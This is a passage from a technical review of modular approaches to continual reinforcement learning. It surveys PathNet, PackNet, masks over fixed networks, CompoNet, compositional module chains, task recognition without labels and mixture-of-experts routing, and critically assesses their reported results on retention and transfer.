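An evolutionary procedure selects the path while gradient descent trains the weights. Each of 64 parallel workers starts with a random path, plays ten episodes and updates only the modules on that path. It then compares its total reward with those of 20 other workers. If any of them did at least as well, it copies the best one's path with small random changes. The workers gradually converge on similar paths.

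When the first task ends, the researchers freeze the modules on the best path, reset all the others to random values and start a new set of paths for the second task. The frozen path stays active, so the new path can use its features. Without the reset, transfer was no better than with fine-tuning. The agent stores only the pool, the output layers and a list of the modules each task uses, so memory grows very little. However, the pool can run out of free modules, since two full paths that share no modules occupy eight of the ten in every layer.

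On pairs of Atari games, PathNet's area under the learning curve on the second game averaged 1.33 times that of a network trained from scratch, compared with 1.16 times for fine-tuning. Leaving out one pair, River Raid followed by Robotank, lowers these averages to 1.17 and 1.05. In three maze games, PathNet averaged 1.26 and fine-tuning 1.00, but without PathNet's best pair the averages are 0.93 and 0.98. Fernando and colleagues reported the best run for each pair, and they searched 243 settings for PathNet but only 45 for the comparison methods on Atari. These results are weak evidence that evolved paths improve transfer. Each experiment had only two tasks, so the results don't show how many tasks would fit in one network.

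PathNet is also unusual in assigning credit to whole paths. The reward determines which paths survive, without distinguishing the contributions of the modules on them. In the maze experiments, Fernando and colleagues estimated each module's usefulness from the average reward of all paths that included it. They then copied the weights of useful modules into others, which improved performance on some of the games. The estimate is crude because a useless module can score well by appearing on good paths.

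### PackNet

PackNet divides a network into individual weights rather than larger blocks. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, designed it for image classification, and later researchers applied it to reinforcement learning. It handles each task in four steps:

1. Train all the free weights on the task, with the frozen weights of earlier tasks also in use.
2. Set the smallest of the newly trained weights in each layer, usually 50% or 75% of them, to zero.
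3. Retrain the remaining new weights to recover the lost accuracy.
4. Freeze these weights and leave the zeroed ones free for the next task.

Suppose a layer has 25 weights. After training on the first task, the agent keeps ten and frees the other 15. It trains those 15 on the second task and keeps ten of them, which leaves five for the third. The agent records which task each weight was kept for, and when it returns to an old task, it switches off the weights added for later ones. Mallya and Lazebnik also froze the biases and normalisation parameters after the first task, so that later training could not affect earlier tasks through these shared parameters.

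Their network for four image tasks took up 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate networks. Pruning the first task to a quarter of its weights raised its error from 28.4% to 30.9%. Errors on the three added tasks were 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points higher than those of separate networks. Later training did not change the error on any earlier task, so each task lost accuracy when the researchers pruned it. If every task keeps a quarter of the weights available to it, the free capacity shrinks to 0.75⁴, or 32%, of the network by the start of the fifth task.

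### Masks over a network that never trains

*Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues, 2022) leaves the network's weights at their random starting values. For each task, the agent learns a score for every weight and uses the weight only if its score is above zero. A layer with input x computes (W ⊙ M)x, where W holds the random weights, M is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The step from a score to a zero or one has no useful gradient, so training treats the mask as if it changed in proportion to the scores.

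Training changes only the scores, and each task has its own set. The shared network cannot cause interference because it never changes. After training on a task, the agent needs to store only one bit per weight for that task, so memory grows linearly with the number of tasks.

Binary masks worked well when the agent chose from a few discrete actions. On ten simulated robot tasks with continuous actions, they reached a total success score of 20 (95% confidence interval ±51), while masks that kept the numerical value of each positive mask score reached 247 (±157), with three runs each. These continuous masks save much less memory, because each can contain as many numbers as the network has weights.

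When an agent uses independent masks, what it learned on earlier tasks doesn't help it learn new ones. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues also built new masks from a weighted mix of the old scores and a new random set. Training changes the mixing weights and the new scores but not the old scores. They tested this on navigation tasks with increasingly long routes. Random exploration would complete the longest route in about one episode in 177,147. An agent that started with equal weights on all masks learned all eight tasks and had a total score of 720, compared with 533 for the agent with independent masks. Both agents kept what they had learned, so the difference comes from transfer. Mixing was less successful on the robot tasks, where forward transfer was negative (−0.33 or −0.61, depending on the starting weights).

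### CompoNet's policy modules

*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) combines the outputs of whole policies. Its network, CompoNet, adds a module for each task and freezes the earlier ones. The new module receives the current state and every earlier module's output for that state. Each output is a set of action probabilities or, when actions are continuous, an average action.

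The module is designed for three situations. An earlier policy may already solve the new task, a combination of earlier policies and the current state may solve it, or the earlier policies may be useless. Each module contains two attention heads and a small network called the internal policy. An attention head computes a weighted average whose weights depend on how well a "query" matches a set of "keys".

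The output attention head proposes an action by blending the earlier policies:

v = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) Φ

Φ is a table with one row for each earlier module's output. The query q comes from the current state, the keys K come from the rows of Φ and their positions, and d is the length of the query. The input attention head computes another weighted average, over learned transformations of v and the earlier outputs. The internal policy takes this average and the current state and produces a correction. The module adds the correction to v to form its output, rescaling the sum if necessary.

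Suppose the robot can push, pull or lift. The door policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the box policy gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With attention weights of 0.9 on the door policy and 0.1 on the box policy, the proposal v is 0.73, 0.10 and 0.17. If pushing is right, the internal policy can output zeros and leave the proposal unchanged. If the new door has to be pulled, it can add −0.5, 0.6 and −0.1, which gives 0.23, 0.70 and 0.07. If neither old policy helps, the internal policy can learn to override the proposal in every state.

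Malagón and colleagues checked this behaviour in Space Invaders. They first gave a new module access to one policy trained on the same task and four that produced random outputs. The output head concentrated on the trained policy, and the agent learned faster than from scratch. When all five earlier policies were random, the module soon relied mainly on its internal policy, and the agent learned about as well as from scratch. They also shifted the trained policy's action probabilities by one position, so that copying it would fail. The full module still used the policy and learned much faster than from scratch, but a version without the input attention head did not.

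The size of a CompoNet module depends on the number of actions and the width of its layers, not on the number of earlier modules, so the total number of parameters grows linearly with the number of tasks. Choosing an action requires running every module in turn, and each module attends to all the earlier ones, so in theory the computation grows quadratically. Measurements with up to 300 tasks showed no clear quadratic growth.

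### Results beside a saved copy per task

Malagón and colleagues tested CompoNet on three task sequences, with a million training steps per task and ten runs per method. The first had ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, repeated once to make 20. The other two used ten modes of Space Invaders and seven modes of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road (though the appendix lists success thresholds for eight Freeway tasks). They measured final performance as an average success rate. In the Atari games, an episode counted as a success if it scored at least 90% of the average that all methods reached after training.

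The most informative comparison is with a monolithic network that trains on one task after another. The researchers save a copy after each task and later use the task label to load the right one. Without the saved copies, this is ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Method | Meta-World, final performance | Space Invaders, final performance | Freeway, final performance |
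|---|---|---|---|
| CompoNet | 0.42 ± 0.49 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuning with a saved copy per task | 0.37 ± 0.48 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.81 ± 0.01 |
| Progressive networks | 0.41 ± 0.49 | 0.71 ± 0.25 | 0.47 ± 0.28 |
| PackNet | 0.24 ± 0.40 | 0.63 ± 0.33 | 0.51 ± 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning without saved copies | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.44 ± 0.50 | 0.15 ± 0.36 |

Forward transfer was as follows. Saving copies doesn't affect it, so one row covers both versions of fine-tuning.

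| Method | Meta-World, forward transfer | Space Invaders, forward transfer | Freeway, forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompoNet | 0.01 ± 0.14 | 0.74 ± 0.22 | 0.80 ± 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.21 ± 0.38 | 0.73 ± 0.25 | 0.64 ± 0.09 |
| Progressive networks | −0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.30 ± 0.18 |
| PackNet | −0.67 ± 1.38 | 0.36 ± 0.31 | 0.31 ± 0.25 |

Saving a copy of the network after each task raised the final performance of fine-tuning from 0.03 to 0.37 on Meta-World, from 0.44 to 0.99 on Space Invaders and from 0.15 to 0.81 on Freeway. Fine-tuning learns the same way with or without saved copies, and neither version divides its network into modules. CompoNet scored 0.39, 0.55 and 0.79 higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the three benchmarks, but only 0.05, 0 and 0.13 higher than fine-tuning with saved copies. Comparing it with ordinary fine-tuning alone would therefore overstate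 the benefit of its modules. Progressive networks and PackNet did worse than fine-tuning with saved copies on both Atari games.

The gain of 0.05 on Meta-World is weak evidence of an improvement. Each test there either succeeds or fails, so a 42% success rate gives a standard deviation of 0.49. Even if all 200 results per method (20 tasks with ten runs each) were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05. On two of the ten distinct tasks, no method succeeded consistently.

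CompoNet has a clearer advantage on Freeway, where the agent receives a reward only when it crosses the road. An agent that starts with a policy for crossing one road finds rewards on the next road sooner. When Malagón and colleagues removed the output attention head, performance fell on every Freeway task except the first, but changed little on Space Invaders. This supports the idea that reusing policies helps when rewards are rare. However, CompoNet also initializes each new module's image encoder with a copy of the previous module's encoder. Fine-tuning also starts from a trained encoder, but progressive networks in their original form start each column from random weights. Some of CompoNet's lead over progressive networks may therefore come from the encoder.

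The second half of the Meta-World sequence repeats earlier tasks, so CompoNet already had a frozen policy for each of them, but average forward transfer was only 0.01. The training procedure may explain this, since fine-tuning a network on the same Meta-World task it had just learned brought no special benefit either. Malagón and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to starting each task with an empty store of experience and mostly random actions.

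PackNet's low scores also reflect a much smaller network. Malagón and colleagues gave each task an equal share of the weights, 5% in a sequence of 20, which required knowing the number of tasks in advance. On the first Space Invaders tasks, PackNet's success rate was high before pruning and very low afterwards. By contrast, the saved-copy agent used 20 full networks for the Meta-World sequence. The table therefore compares methods as their designers intended them, with networks of different sizes.

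### Separate models of the environment

Some agents plan with a learned model of the environment, which predicts the next observation and reward after each action. *Modular Networks Prevent Catastrophic Interference in Model-Based Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schiewer and Wiskott, 2021) compares a single model with a set of isolated models, one per task, with the same total number of parameters. The agent trained on all tasks during the same period, so the experiment tests interference rather than retention.

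They used three small mazes and two tasks from the shooting game VizDoom. The agent first collected experience by acting randomly, and an image encoder learned to compress the observations. The researchers then trained the models. A classifier trained on the true task labels identified the task from recent observations and actions, then selected the matching model. For a fair comparison, the single model also learned to predict the task label.

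The two designs performed similarly in the easiest maze, but the isolated models earned higher rewards in the other two mazes and in both VizDoom tasks. To find out why, Schiewer and Wiskott had both designs predict 50 steps ahead in the mazes. The single model more often predicted images that matched none of the mazes, and its predictions sometimes changed from one maze to another. A plan based on such predictions can lead towards a reward that isn't there. The isolated models confused the mazes much less often.

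This is better evidence for modules than a comparison with a smaller network, but the experiment was small. The 60 maze trials per task came from three training runs, and the 35 trials per VizDoom task came from one. The significance tests compare trials, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. The single model also had to predict the task label but did not receive the classifier's answer as an input. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model the task's identity rather than from separating the parameters.

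### Does retention come from the modules?

In the sequential experiments, freezing each old policy and using the task label to select it are enough to prevent forgetting. The saved-copy agent does both and forgets nothing, although its network is monolithic. Malagón and colleagues report forgetting only for ordinary fine-tuning and for an agent that starts each task with a new network and discards the old one. The other methods have zero forgetting by design.

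Because freezing prevents forgetting in these experiments, they test whether modules improve transfer rather than retention. CompoNet's result on Freeway is the best evidence that modules can improve transfer. The experiments also show little about structural credit assignment, because the researchers decide in advance that every reward will train only the newest module.

Without the task label, the agent may select the wrong policy. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kessler and colleagues that separates this failure from forgetting. The same observation required different actions under different objectives, as when a robot at a door must open it for one task and lock it for another. Kessler and colleagues gave each objective a separate output layer and used the rewards during evaluation to find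 the right one. Training still relied on known task boundaries, and the network gained an output layer for each task.

### Methods without a task label

According to Pan and colleagues, most continual reinforcement learning methods still assume separate tasks with clear boundaries. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the limited progress on learning without task labels mainly to the difficulty of recognising when a task has changed. Some recent designs still use these labels. *TSN-Affinity* (2026), for example, learns task-specific masks from recorded experience, but is given the task's identity at test time to select the mask.

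*Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition* (2025) replaces the task label with autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an observation and reconstruct it. If an existing autoencoder recognises the observation, the agent uses the policy for that environment; otherwise it treats the environment as new and adds capacity. The method stores no old training data. In tests that included grid environments that changed at random between episodes, it identified both new and familiar environments.

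Researchers have tried similar ideas outside reinforcement learning:

- *Modular Continual Learning via Zero-Leakage Reconstruction Routing and Autonomous Task Discovery* (2026) also uses reconstruction error. On synthetic data, the error was 0.0014 when a familiar task returned and 0.2105 for a new one. The method assumes that each task arrives in a continuous block.
- *iGSP* (2026), a method for models that process images and text, compares a batch of inputs with a stored summary of each task. If no summary is close enough, it uses only the original frozen model.
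- *CRAFT* (2026) trains a classifier to identify the task from the model's internal response to several prompts. It keeps old prompts and refits the classifier after every task, so the classifier doesn't forget, but this protection depends on stored data.

All of these methods need inputs that differ between tasks. An autoencoder that receives only images of the door cannot distinguish the task of opening it from the task of locking it. Many of the navigation tasks that Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues used also have the same images but different goals. An agent would have to use rewards or recent experience to tell them apart, and it might have to make mistakes before it could identify the task.

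Another option is to fix the router in advance. Meinert and colleagues describe Gated Linear Networks, in which fixed gates use the input to select a set of weights for each neuron. Each neuron then learns from its own prediction error, without backpropagation. These networks resist forgetting without task labels, and their router cannot forget because it doesn't learn. Researchers have tested them on supervised prediction and on simple reward problems in which an action doesn't affect the next state, so it is unclear how well they would work for a robot whose actions affect later states.

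Some agents that work without task labels have no separate module for each task. In 3RL, a recurrent network summarises recent states, actions and rewards so that a single policy can infer the task. Its replay method still keeps current and old experience apart, so training depends on knowing when the task changes. PT-DQN estimates the value of actions by adding a slowly changing estimate to a temporary one that adapts quickly and then fades. Meinert and colleagues note that one version needs neither task labels nor task boundaries, even during training. It separates knowledge by how long it remains useful rather than by task.

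### Capacity, memory and improvement of old skills

Giving each task its own parameters takes either more memory or a larger share of a fixed network. The estimates below show the storage needed for 20 tasks as a multiple of that for one ordinary network. They assume 32-bit weights and exclude the output layers.

| Arrangement | Approximate storage |
|---|---|
| Saved copy per task | 20 |
| Progressive network with full lateral connections | up to 210 |
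| Fixed network with binary masks | 1.6 |
| Fixed network with continuous masks | up to 21 |
| PackNet | 1.2 |

The most compact methods limit what the network can learn for each task. PackNet leaves fewer free weights for each new task, and a binary mask can only select from random weights. CompoNet avoids this limit by adding a full module for every task, even when a task repeats. Meinert and colleagues argue that all agents that keep a separate model for each task shift the difficulty from forgetting to storage, model size or computation.

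Freezing also rules out backward transfer. If practice with boxes improves the robot's grip, the robot could train a new door module that uses the better grip, but this takes more memory, and the robot has to know that the new module replaces the old one. The same applies if someone fits a different handle to the door, because the old policy is fully retained but no longer opens the door.

Resuming training on an old task has another drawback in CompoNet, which applies the modular design only to the policy and restarts the critic for every task. An agent returning to the door task would therefore have to learn its value estimates again. Designs that let later tasks update old modules can improve earlier skills, but they bring back the risk of interference.

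## Modules shared by several tasks

Many tasks have parts in common, so an agent doesn't need a separate module for each task. Suppose one robot arm has learned to lift a box and a different arm has learned to lift a plate. If the agent has one module for each arm and one for each object, it can combine existing modules to lift the plate with the first arm. It needs only as many modules as there are arms and objects, usually far fewer than the number of tasks. But many tasks depend on each module, so training on one task can damage performance on the others.

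### A task as a chain of modules

*Modular Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neural Composition* (Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton, 2022) describes an agent of this kind. In the paper's robot tasks, a policy is a chain of three modules. The obstacle module receives the obstacle's position. The object module receives the object's position and the obstacle module's output. The arm module receives the goal, the arm's state and the object module's output, and computes the action. The chain stays the same throughout a task.

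Giving each module only part of the state made the modules easier to recombine. In an earlier design, the first module received the whole state and had to pass on everything the later modules needed. Agents with that design needed more training tasks before their modules worked in new combinations. The drawback of the restricted design is that someone has to tell the agent which parts of the state each type of module should receive.

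### How far an update reaches

Consider a grid of 4 × 4 × 4 tasks, with four obstacles, four objects and four arms. The agent needs 12 modules for the 64 tasks. Each module is used in 4 × 4 = 16 tasks, since the other two types can vary freely. Any given task overlaps with the other 63 as follows.

| Modules in common with the given task | Number of other tasks |
|---|---|
| Two | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| One | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |
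| None | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |

In the modular network, training on one task can change the policies for 36 of the other 63 tasks, but not for the remaining 27. In a monolithic network, it can change all 63.

For example, suppose the correct action is a single number, and the agent adds the output of an object module to that of an arm module. It correctly outputs 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 for the box with arm A. The agent then trains on the box with arm B, where it outputs 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 but should output 1.1. Gradient descent divides the correction equally, so the output of the box module rises to 0.8 and that of the arm B module to 0.3. This solves the new task, but the output for the box with arm A is now 1.2. The outputs for arm B with other objects have also shifted by 0.2. If only the arm B module was wrong, half of the correction went to the wrong module.

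### Training on copies, then updating the originals

Mendez and colleagues' algorithm limits this damage by separating the search for a solution from the update of the shared modules. It has four stages:

1. **Initialisation.** The agent trains on the first few tasks with a different set of modules for each, until it has trained every module once.
2. **Selection.** For each later task, the agent tries every combination of modules for ten episodes, without changing their parameters, and picks the one with the highest average return.
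3. **Exploration.** It copies the selected modules and trains the copies on the task with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update moves the policy.
4. **Offline update.** It trains the original modules on stored experience from the new task and from earlier tasks that use any of the same modules. It no longer needs the copies.

The first stage provides a varied set of modules to choose from. Ideally, the first tasks share no components, but the agent also did well on the grid when the tasks came in random order.

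*Lifelong Machine Learning of Functionally Compositional Structures* (Méndez Méndez, 2022) explains why the agent selects modules before training them. If it adapted the modules while comparing combinations, it could settle on one that works only after drastic changes, which would harm performance on earlier tasks. If the modules stay fixed during selection, the agent tends to choose a combination that already nearly works.

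Exploration is necessary because modules that have never worked together rarely solve a task right away, and a reinforcement learning agent has no existing data set of good behaviour to learn from. Early in training, the agent also learns much that is wrong, and these mistakes go into the copies instead of the original modules. The agent needs the fourth stage because keeping all the copies would require a new network for every task, and the original modules would never improve.

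Learning from stored data has its own risk, because the agent cannot test an action to correct an estimate that is too high. The fourth stage therefore uses batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). Here the critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. The actor learns to imitate the stored actions. The critic's target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taken only over actions with π(a′|s′) > τ

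where π is the actor's policy and τ a threshold. Suppose the actor gives three actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and the critic values them at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Without the threshold, the critic would learn from the 0.9, although the data contain almost no evidence about that action. With τ = 0.1, it uses 0.5. Robot arms have too many possible actions to compare, so in the robot tasks the agent samples ten from the actor.

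### Results on 64 grid tasks

In the grid world, the agent has to reach a target of one of four colours. On the way it meets walls with a door, lava, food or harmless floor markings. There are also four sets of controls, including one in which the command that normally turns the agent right moves it forward. The agent trained on all 64 tasks in sequence, with a million steps for each. Mendez and colleagues tested one version that was told which modules each task needed and another that had to search for them. They compared both with separate agents, each trained on a single task.

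Over six runs, both versions learned faster than the separate agents and kept their earlier skills. The version given the correct choice of modules also improved on old tasks after training on later ones. The modular agent had 86,350 trainable parameters, compared with 1,080,320 across the 64 separate agents.

The parameter count does not include the stored experience, however. The agent replayed 100,000 samples per task, or 6.4 million for the full sequence, and each observation contains 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 values. At one byte per value, the observations take up about 2.2 gigabytes. The 64 separate networks would fit into 4.3 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, and they forget nothing. Saving a network per task therefore takes much less storage if the only goal is retention. The modular agent's advantage here is that it learns new tasks faster.

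Mendez and colleagues also tested whether the modules had specialised. In an agent trained on all tasks together, they replaced one module in the chain with another of the same type. Using the wrong target or control module reduced performance almost to the level of random behaviour, while using the wrong module for static objects did little harm. Specialisation suggests that different modules learned different things during training, but it is only weak evidence of better credit assignment, because the researchers had chosen the modules for each task and limited their inputs.

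### Results on 48 robot tasks

The robot tasks combined four commercial arms, four objects (a can, a milk carton, a cereal box and a loaf of bread) and three settings (no obstacle, a wall or a door frame). The modular agents again learned fastest. They used 165,970 parameters, compared with 1,040,304 for 48 separate agents. These results come from only three runs.

Retention was worse than on the grid. The offline update lowered performance on the task the agent had just learned, and training on later tasks recovered only part of the loss. Mendez and colleagues count this recovery as backward transfer, which is correct when measured from the end of the offline stage. If an agent scores 0.9 after exploration, 0.6 after the offline update and 0.7 at the end of training, backward transfer is +0.1 from the offline stage but −0.2 from the end of exploration. The second number is the relevant one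 for a user who wants the robot to keep the skill it had after exploration.

Mendez and colleagues also had to change the exploration stage. The copied modules tended to produce extreme actions, which left the agent little room to try alternatives. The researchers therefore limited the size of the actions and fixed the amount of random variation. If the selected modules had no success at first, they also shrank the output layer's weights to a hundredth of their original values. These changes made the tasks learnable, but because of them a new combination of modules often needed further training before it worked.

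### Comparison with three monolithic agents

Mendez and colleagues compared their agent with three methods that use a monolithic network:

- **Online EWC** (elastic weight consolidation) trains one network on every task and adds a penalty for moving weights away from the values that earlier tasks needed.
- **CLEAR** trains one network on a mixture of new and stored experience, and encourages it to imitate its old behaviour on the stored part.
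- **Progress and Compress** uses two networks. One learns the new task with help from a fixed shared network. The method then transfers the result into the shared network, with a penalty like that of Online EWC to protect old tasks.

On the grid, Online EWC and CLEAR did much worse than separate agents. Progress and Compress learned new tasks faster than separate agents but forgot old ones. Of the three, the researchers tested only Progress and Compress on the robots, where it forgot severely.

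The modular agent had the advantage of more parameters than the other three methods. The networks for Online EWC and CLEAR had only 18,928, less than a quarter of the modular agent's total, and Progress and Compress had 70,282 on the grid and 104,384 on the robots. However, the other methods received a label listing each task's components, which favoured them over the searching version of the modular agent, which received only the task's number. The researchers wrote their own versions of the three methods because no public code was available, and they changed Progress and Compress slightly so that it could use stored data from the current task.

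### Modules, copies or replay?

The full algorithm differs from the monolithic agents in several ways, and Mendez and colleagues ran two further experiments on the grid that help to separate these differences. In one, they trained the modular network with CLEAR. In the other, they kept the two networks of Progress and Compress but replaced its penalty with BCQ on stored data. Like the modular agent's temporary copies, the Progress and Compress network that learns the new task keeps early mistakes out of the shared parameters.

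| Agent | Modules | New task learned apart from shared parameters | Replay of old tasks | Result on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fast learning, no forgetting |
| Modular network with CLEAR | Yes | No | Yes | Better than CLEAR, far below the full algorithm |
| CLEAR | No | No | Yes | Much worse than separate agents |
| Progress and Compress | No | Yes | No | Fast learning, forgetting |
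| Progress and Compress with BCQ | No | Yes | Yes | Faster learning, almost no forgetting |

The last row matters most for the retention claim. A monolithic agent kept nearly all its skills once it had both replay with BCQ and a separate place to learn, so modules were not necessary for retention on the grid. The result with CLEAR shows that modules and replay were not sufficient without the separate stages.

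On the robots, Progress and Compress with BCQ also avoided forgetting, but its performance fell sharply when it transferred new skills into the shared network. Mendez and colleagues conclude that a monolithic network cannot represent policies for all the tasks. They may be right, but the network's smaller size could also explain the result.

The paper did not test the modular agent with copies but without replay. That test would show how much confining updates to the modules in the chain protects against forgetting. Méndez Méndez made a similar comparison in supervised learning, using a sequence of 40 image classification tasks. The modular networks were trained in either one stage or two. In two-stage training, the network first learns how to combine fixed modules, then briefly updates the modules. The table shows average accuracy across all tasks at the end of the sequence.

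| Protection for old tasks | Monolithic | Modular, one stage | Modular, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 52.7% | 70.6% |
| Replay | 47.4% | 72.8% | 82.1% |

Modules, separate stages and replay each raised accuracy, whether or not the others were present. A two-stage network that froze its modules after initialisation reached 74.6% accuracy. One that kept updating them without replay did about the same, given standard errors of three to four percentage points. Updating shared modules therefore clearly helped only with replay. On another set of tasks, which used CIFAR images and a different way of combining modules, freezing reached 77.2% and updating with replay reached 75.9%.

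These results do not show that confined updates prevent forgetting. The networks in the table blended all their modules with learned weights, so an update could reach every module. Final accuracy also depends on how well a network learned the tasks, as well as how much it retained. With replay, the monolithic network reached only 7.1% on the 20 hardest tasks, which Méndez Méndez attributes to a failure to learn them in the first place.

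### A module learns only from the tasks that use it

Confining updates also has a drawback, because each module sees less data. Experiments on CompoSuite, a set of simulated robot tasks published in 2022, show this most clearly. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) describes CompoSuite as combining four arms, four objects, four obstacle settings and four objectives, such as pushing an object or placing it on a shelf, which gives 4⁴ = 256 tasks.

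CompoSuite compares a modular and a monolithic agent of about the same size, each trained on many tasks at once. Both agents received a label listing each task's components, which the modular agent used to select its modules. Both were then tested on unseen combinations of components without further training. The table gives average success rates over three runs, and its second column is calculated from the number of training tasks.

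| Training tasks | Tasks that train each module | Monolithic, unseen tasks | Modular, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 of 256 | about 14 | 18% | 8% |
| 224 of 256 | about 56 | 41% | 88% |
| 32 of the 64 tasks for one arm | about 8 (32 for the arm) | 49% | 12% |
| 56, of which only one is pick-and-place (tested on other pick-and-place tasks) | 1 for pick-and-place | 9% | 1% |

With 224 training tasks, the modular agent was far better on unseen combinations. On the training tasks themselves, separate agents succeeded around 40% of the time, the monolithic agent did barely better, and the modular agent succeeded about twice as often as the separate agents. With fewer tasks, the monolithic agent generalised better. The developers attribute this to the fact that every parameter of the monolithic agent learns from all the tasks, whereas a module learns only from those that include it. The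 last row is the extreme case, where a module has worked in only one combination and its training has not required it to learn anything that carries over to others.

All the tasks were present throughout training, so these experiments do not test retention. They are still relevant to continual learning, because early in a sequence of tasks each module has been trained on only a few. Old modules therefore can't be relied on to work together immediately, and the agent needs further training, as in Mendez and colleagues' exploration stage.

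### The cost of searching combinations

With d types of module and b modules of each type, the agent stores b × d modules but has to compare bᵈ combinations. At ten episodes per combination and 500 steps per episode, as in the robot tasks, the comparison takes 5,000 × bᵈ steps.

| Modules per type | Types | Modules stored | Combinations | Steps needed for one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 64 | 320,000 |
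| 4 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 1,280,000 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 4,096 | 20,480,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 10,000 | 50,000,000 |

Mendez and colleagues allowed 3.6 million steps per robot task, and a search through 64 combinations of modules uses about 9% of them. With eight modules of each of four types, the search alone would take more than five times the allowed steps. The researchers acknowledge that larger sets of modules would need shortcuts, and Pan and colleagues also criticise the method for scaling poorly.

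One shortcut is to estimate which old skills are relevant instead of trying them out. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent that learns a mask for each task over a fixed network, as in the work of Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues. While the agent practises a new task, it summarises recent states, actions and rewards as a vector and compares it with a stored vector for every earlier task, so the number of comparisons grows linearly with the number of tasks. The sparsemax function turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and sets the weights of the less similar tasks to exactly zero.

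If the agent selects m old masks, the new mask receives a weight of 1/(m + 1) and the old ones share the rest in proportion to their similarity weights. For example, if it selects two old masks with similarity weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the new mask has a weight of 0.33 and the old ones have 0.47 and 0.20. The agent repeats the comparison as it gathers experience, and trains only the new mask.

The agent averaged 0.94 during training on 28 decision-tree tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for agents that learned each task from scratch. On 16 navigation tasks, the averages were 0.73 and 0.23. The agent forgot nothing, as expected with frozen masks. On a sequence of ten robot tasks, however, its similarity weights did worse than weights learned from reward. Nath and colleagues suggest that different layers may need different combinations, but their method applies the same weights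 to every layer.

The similarities are also relative to the other stored tasks. Once the comparison begins, the agent always selects at least one old mask, even if none is relevant, and gives old masks at least half of the total weight. Exhaustive search has a similar weakness because it always returns the best available combination, but it does measure how well that combination performs.

### Reuse in learned models of the environment

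Shared modules can also predict what happens in the environment. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (Zhou, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tests reuse with six sequences of robot tasks, each ending with a task that recombines the earlier ones. In one sequence, the robot learns to pick up and place a cube, then to open a drawer, and finally to open the drawer and put the cube inside.

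One modular agent adds three experts to its model for each task and freezes the older ones. A router learns to blend all the experts. The researchers compared this agent with a similar monolithic agent that kept training a single model. Both used the same image encoder, which the researchers had trained on demonstrations of all the tasks and then frozen. On a scale where 100 is the return of a scripted expert, the modular agent lost an average of 3.85 points on earlier tasks and the monolithic agent lost 34.97. Forward transfer to the final task was about the same, at 36.18 for the modular agent and 38.11 for the monolithic agent.

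The modular agent had this advantage only with the frozen encoder. When the encoder kept learning, the two agents performed about equally, because the inputs to the frozen experts changed. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of modules from that of freezing, and the modular agent had more capacity.

To test whether the modular agent reused old experts, Zhou and colleagues switched off the new ones on the final task. In a sequence about moving a cube between coloured bins, the old experts alone performed almost as well as the full model. The new experts alone and an equal blend of all experts both did poorly in every sequence tested, so the learned weights mattered. But the router's weights did not follow the expected pattern in the three sequences whose final task consists of successive steps, such as opening a drawer and then placing a cube inside. The researchers think this is because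 the router learns one fixed blend for each task, so it cannot switch experts between steps.

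## Learned routers over a sequence of tasks

Most of the agents described so far received a task label or searched through combinations of modules. A learned router needs neither, because it selects experts based on the current input. But training changes the router as well as the experts, so to keep an old skill, the agent has to preserve both the expert that holds the skill and the router scores that select that expert.

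### Top-k and soft mixtures

A top-k mixture uses the hard gating described earlier. If s_e(x) is the router's score for expert e on input x, and S(x) is the set of the k experts with the highest scores, the gates are

g_e(x) = exp(s_e(x)) / Σ_(j in S(x)) exp(s_j(x)) if e is in S(x), and 0 otherwise

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and k = 2, the gates are 0.73, 0.27 and 0. With k = 1, the selected expert has a gate of 1 whatever its score, so this formula gives the router no gradient. Some designs avoid the problem by applying the softmax to all the scores before selecting an expert.

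Soft MoE is a soft mixture for transformers, networks that process an input as a list of vectors called tokens. Each expert has one or more slots, and each slot takes in a blend of all the tokens. Let X have one row per token and Φ one learned column per slot. The layer applies two softmaxes to the product XΦ:

D_ij = exp((XΦ)_ij) / Σ_i′ exp((XΦ)_i′j)

C_ij = exp((XΦ)_ij) / Σ_j′ exp((XΦ)_ij′)

Each column of D sums to one over the tokens and holds the weights that blend them into a slot's input. Each row of C sums to one over the slots and holds the weights that blend the expert outputs into a token's output.

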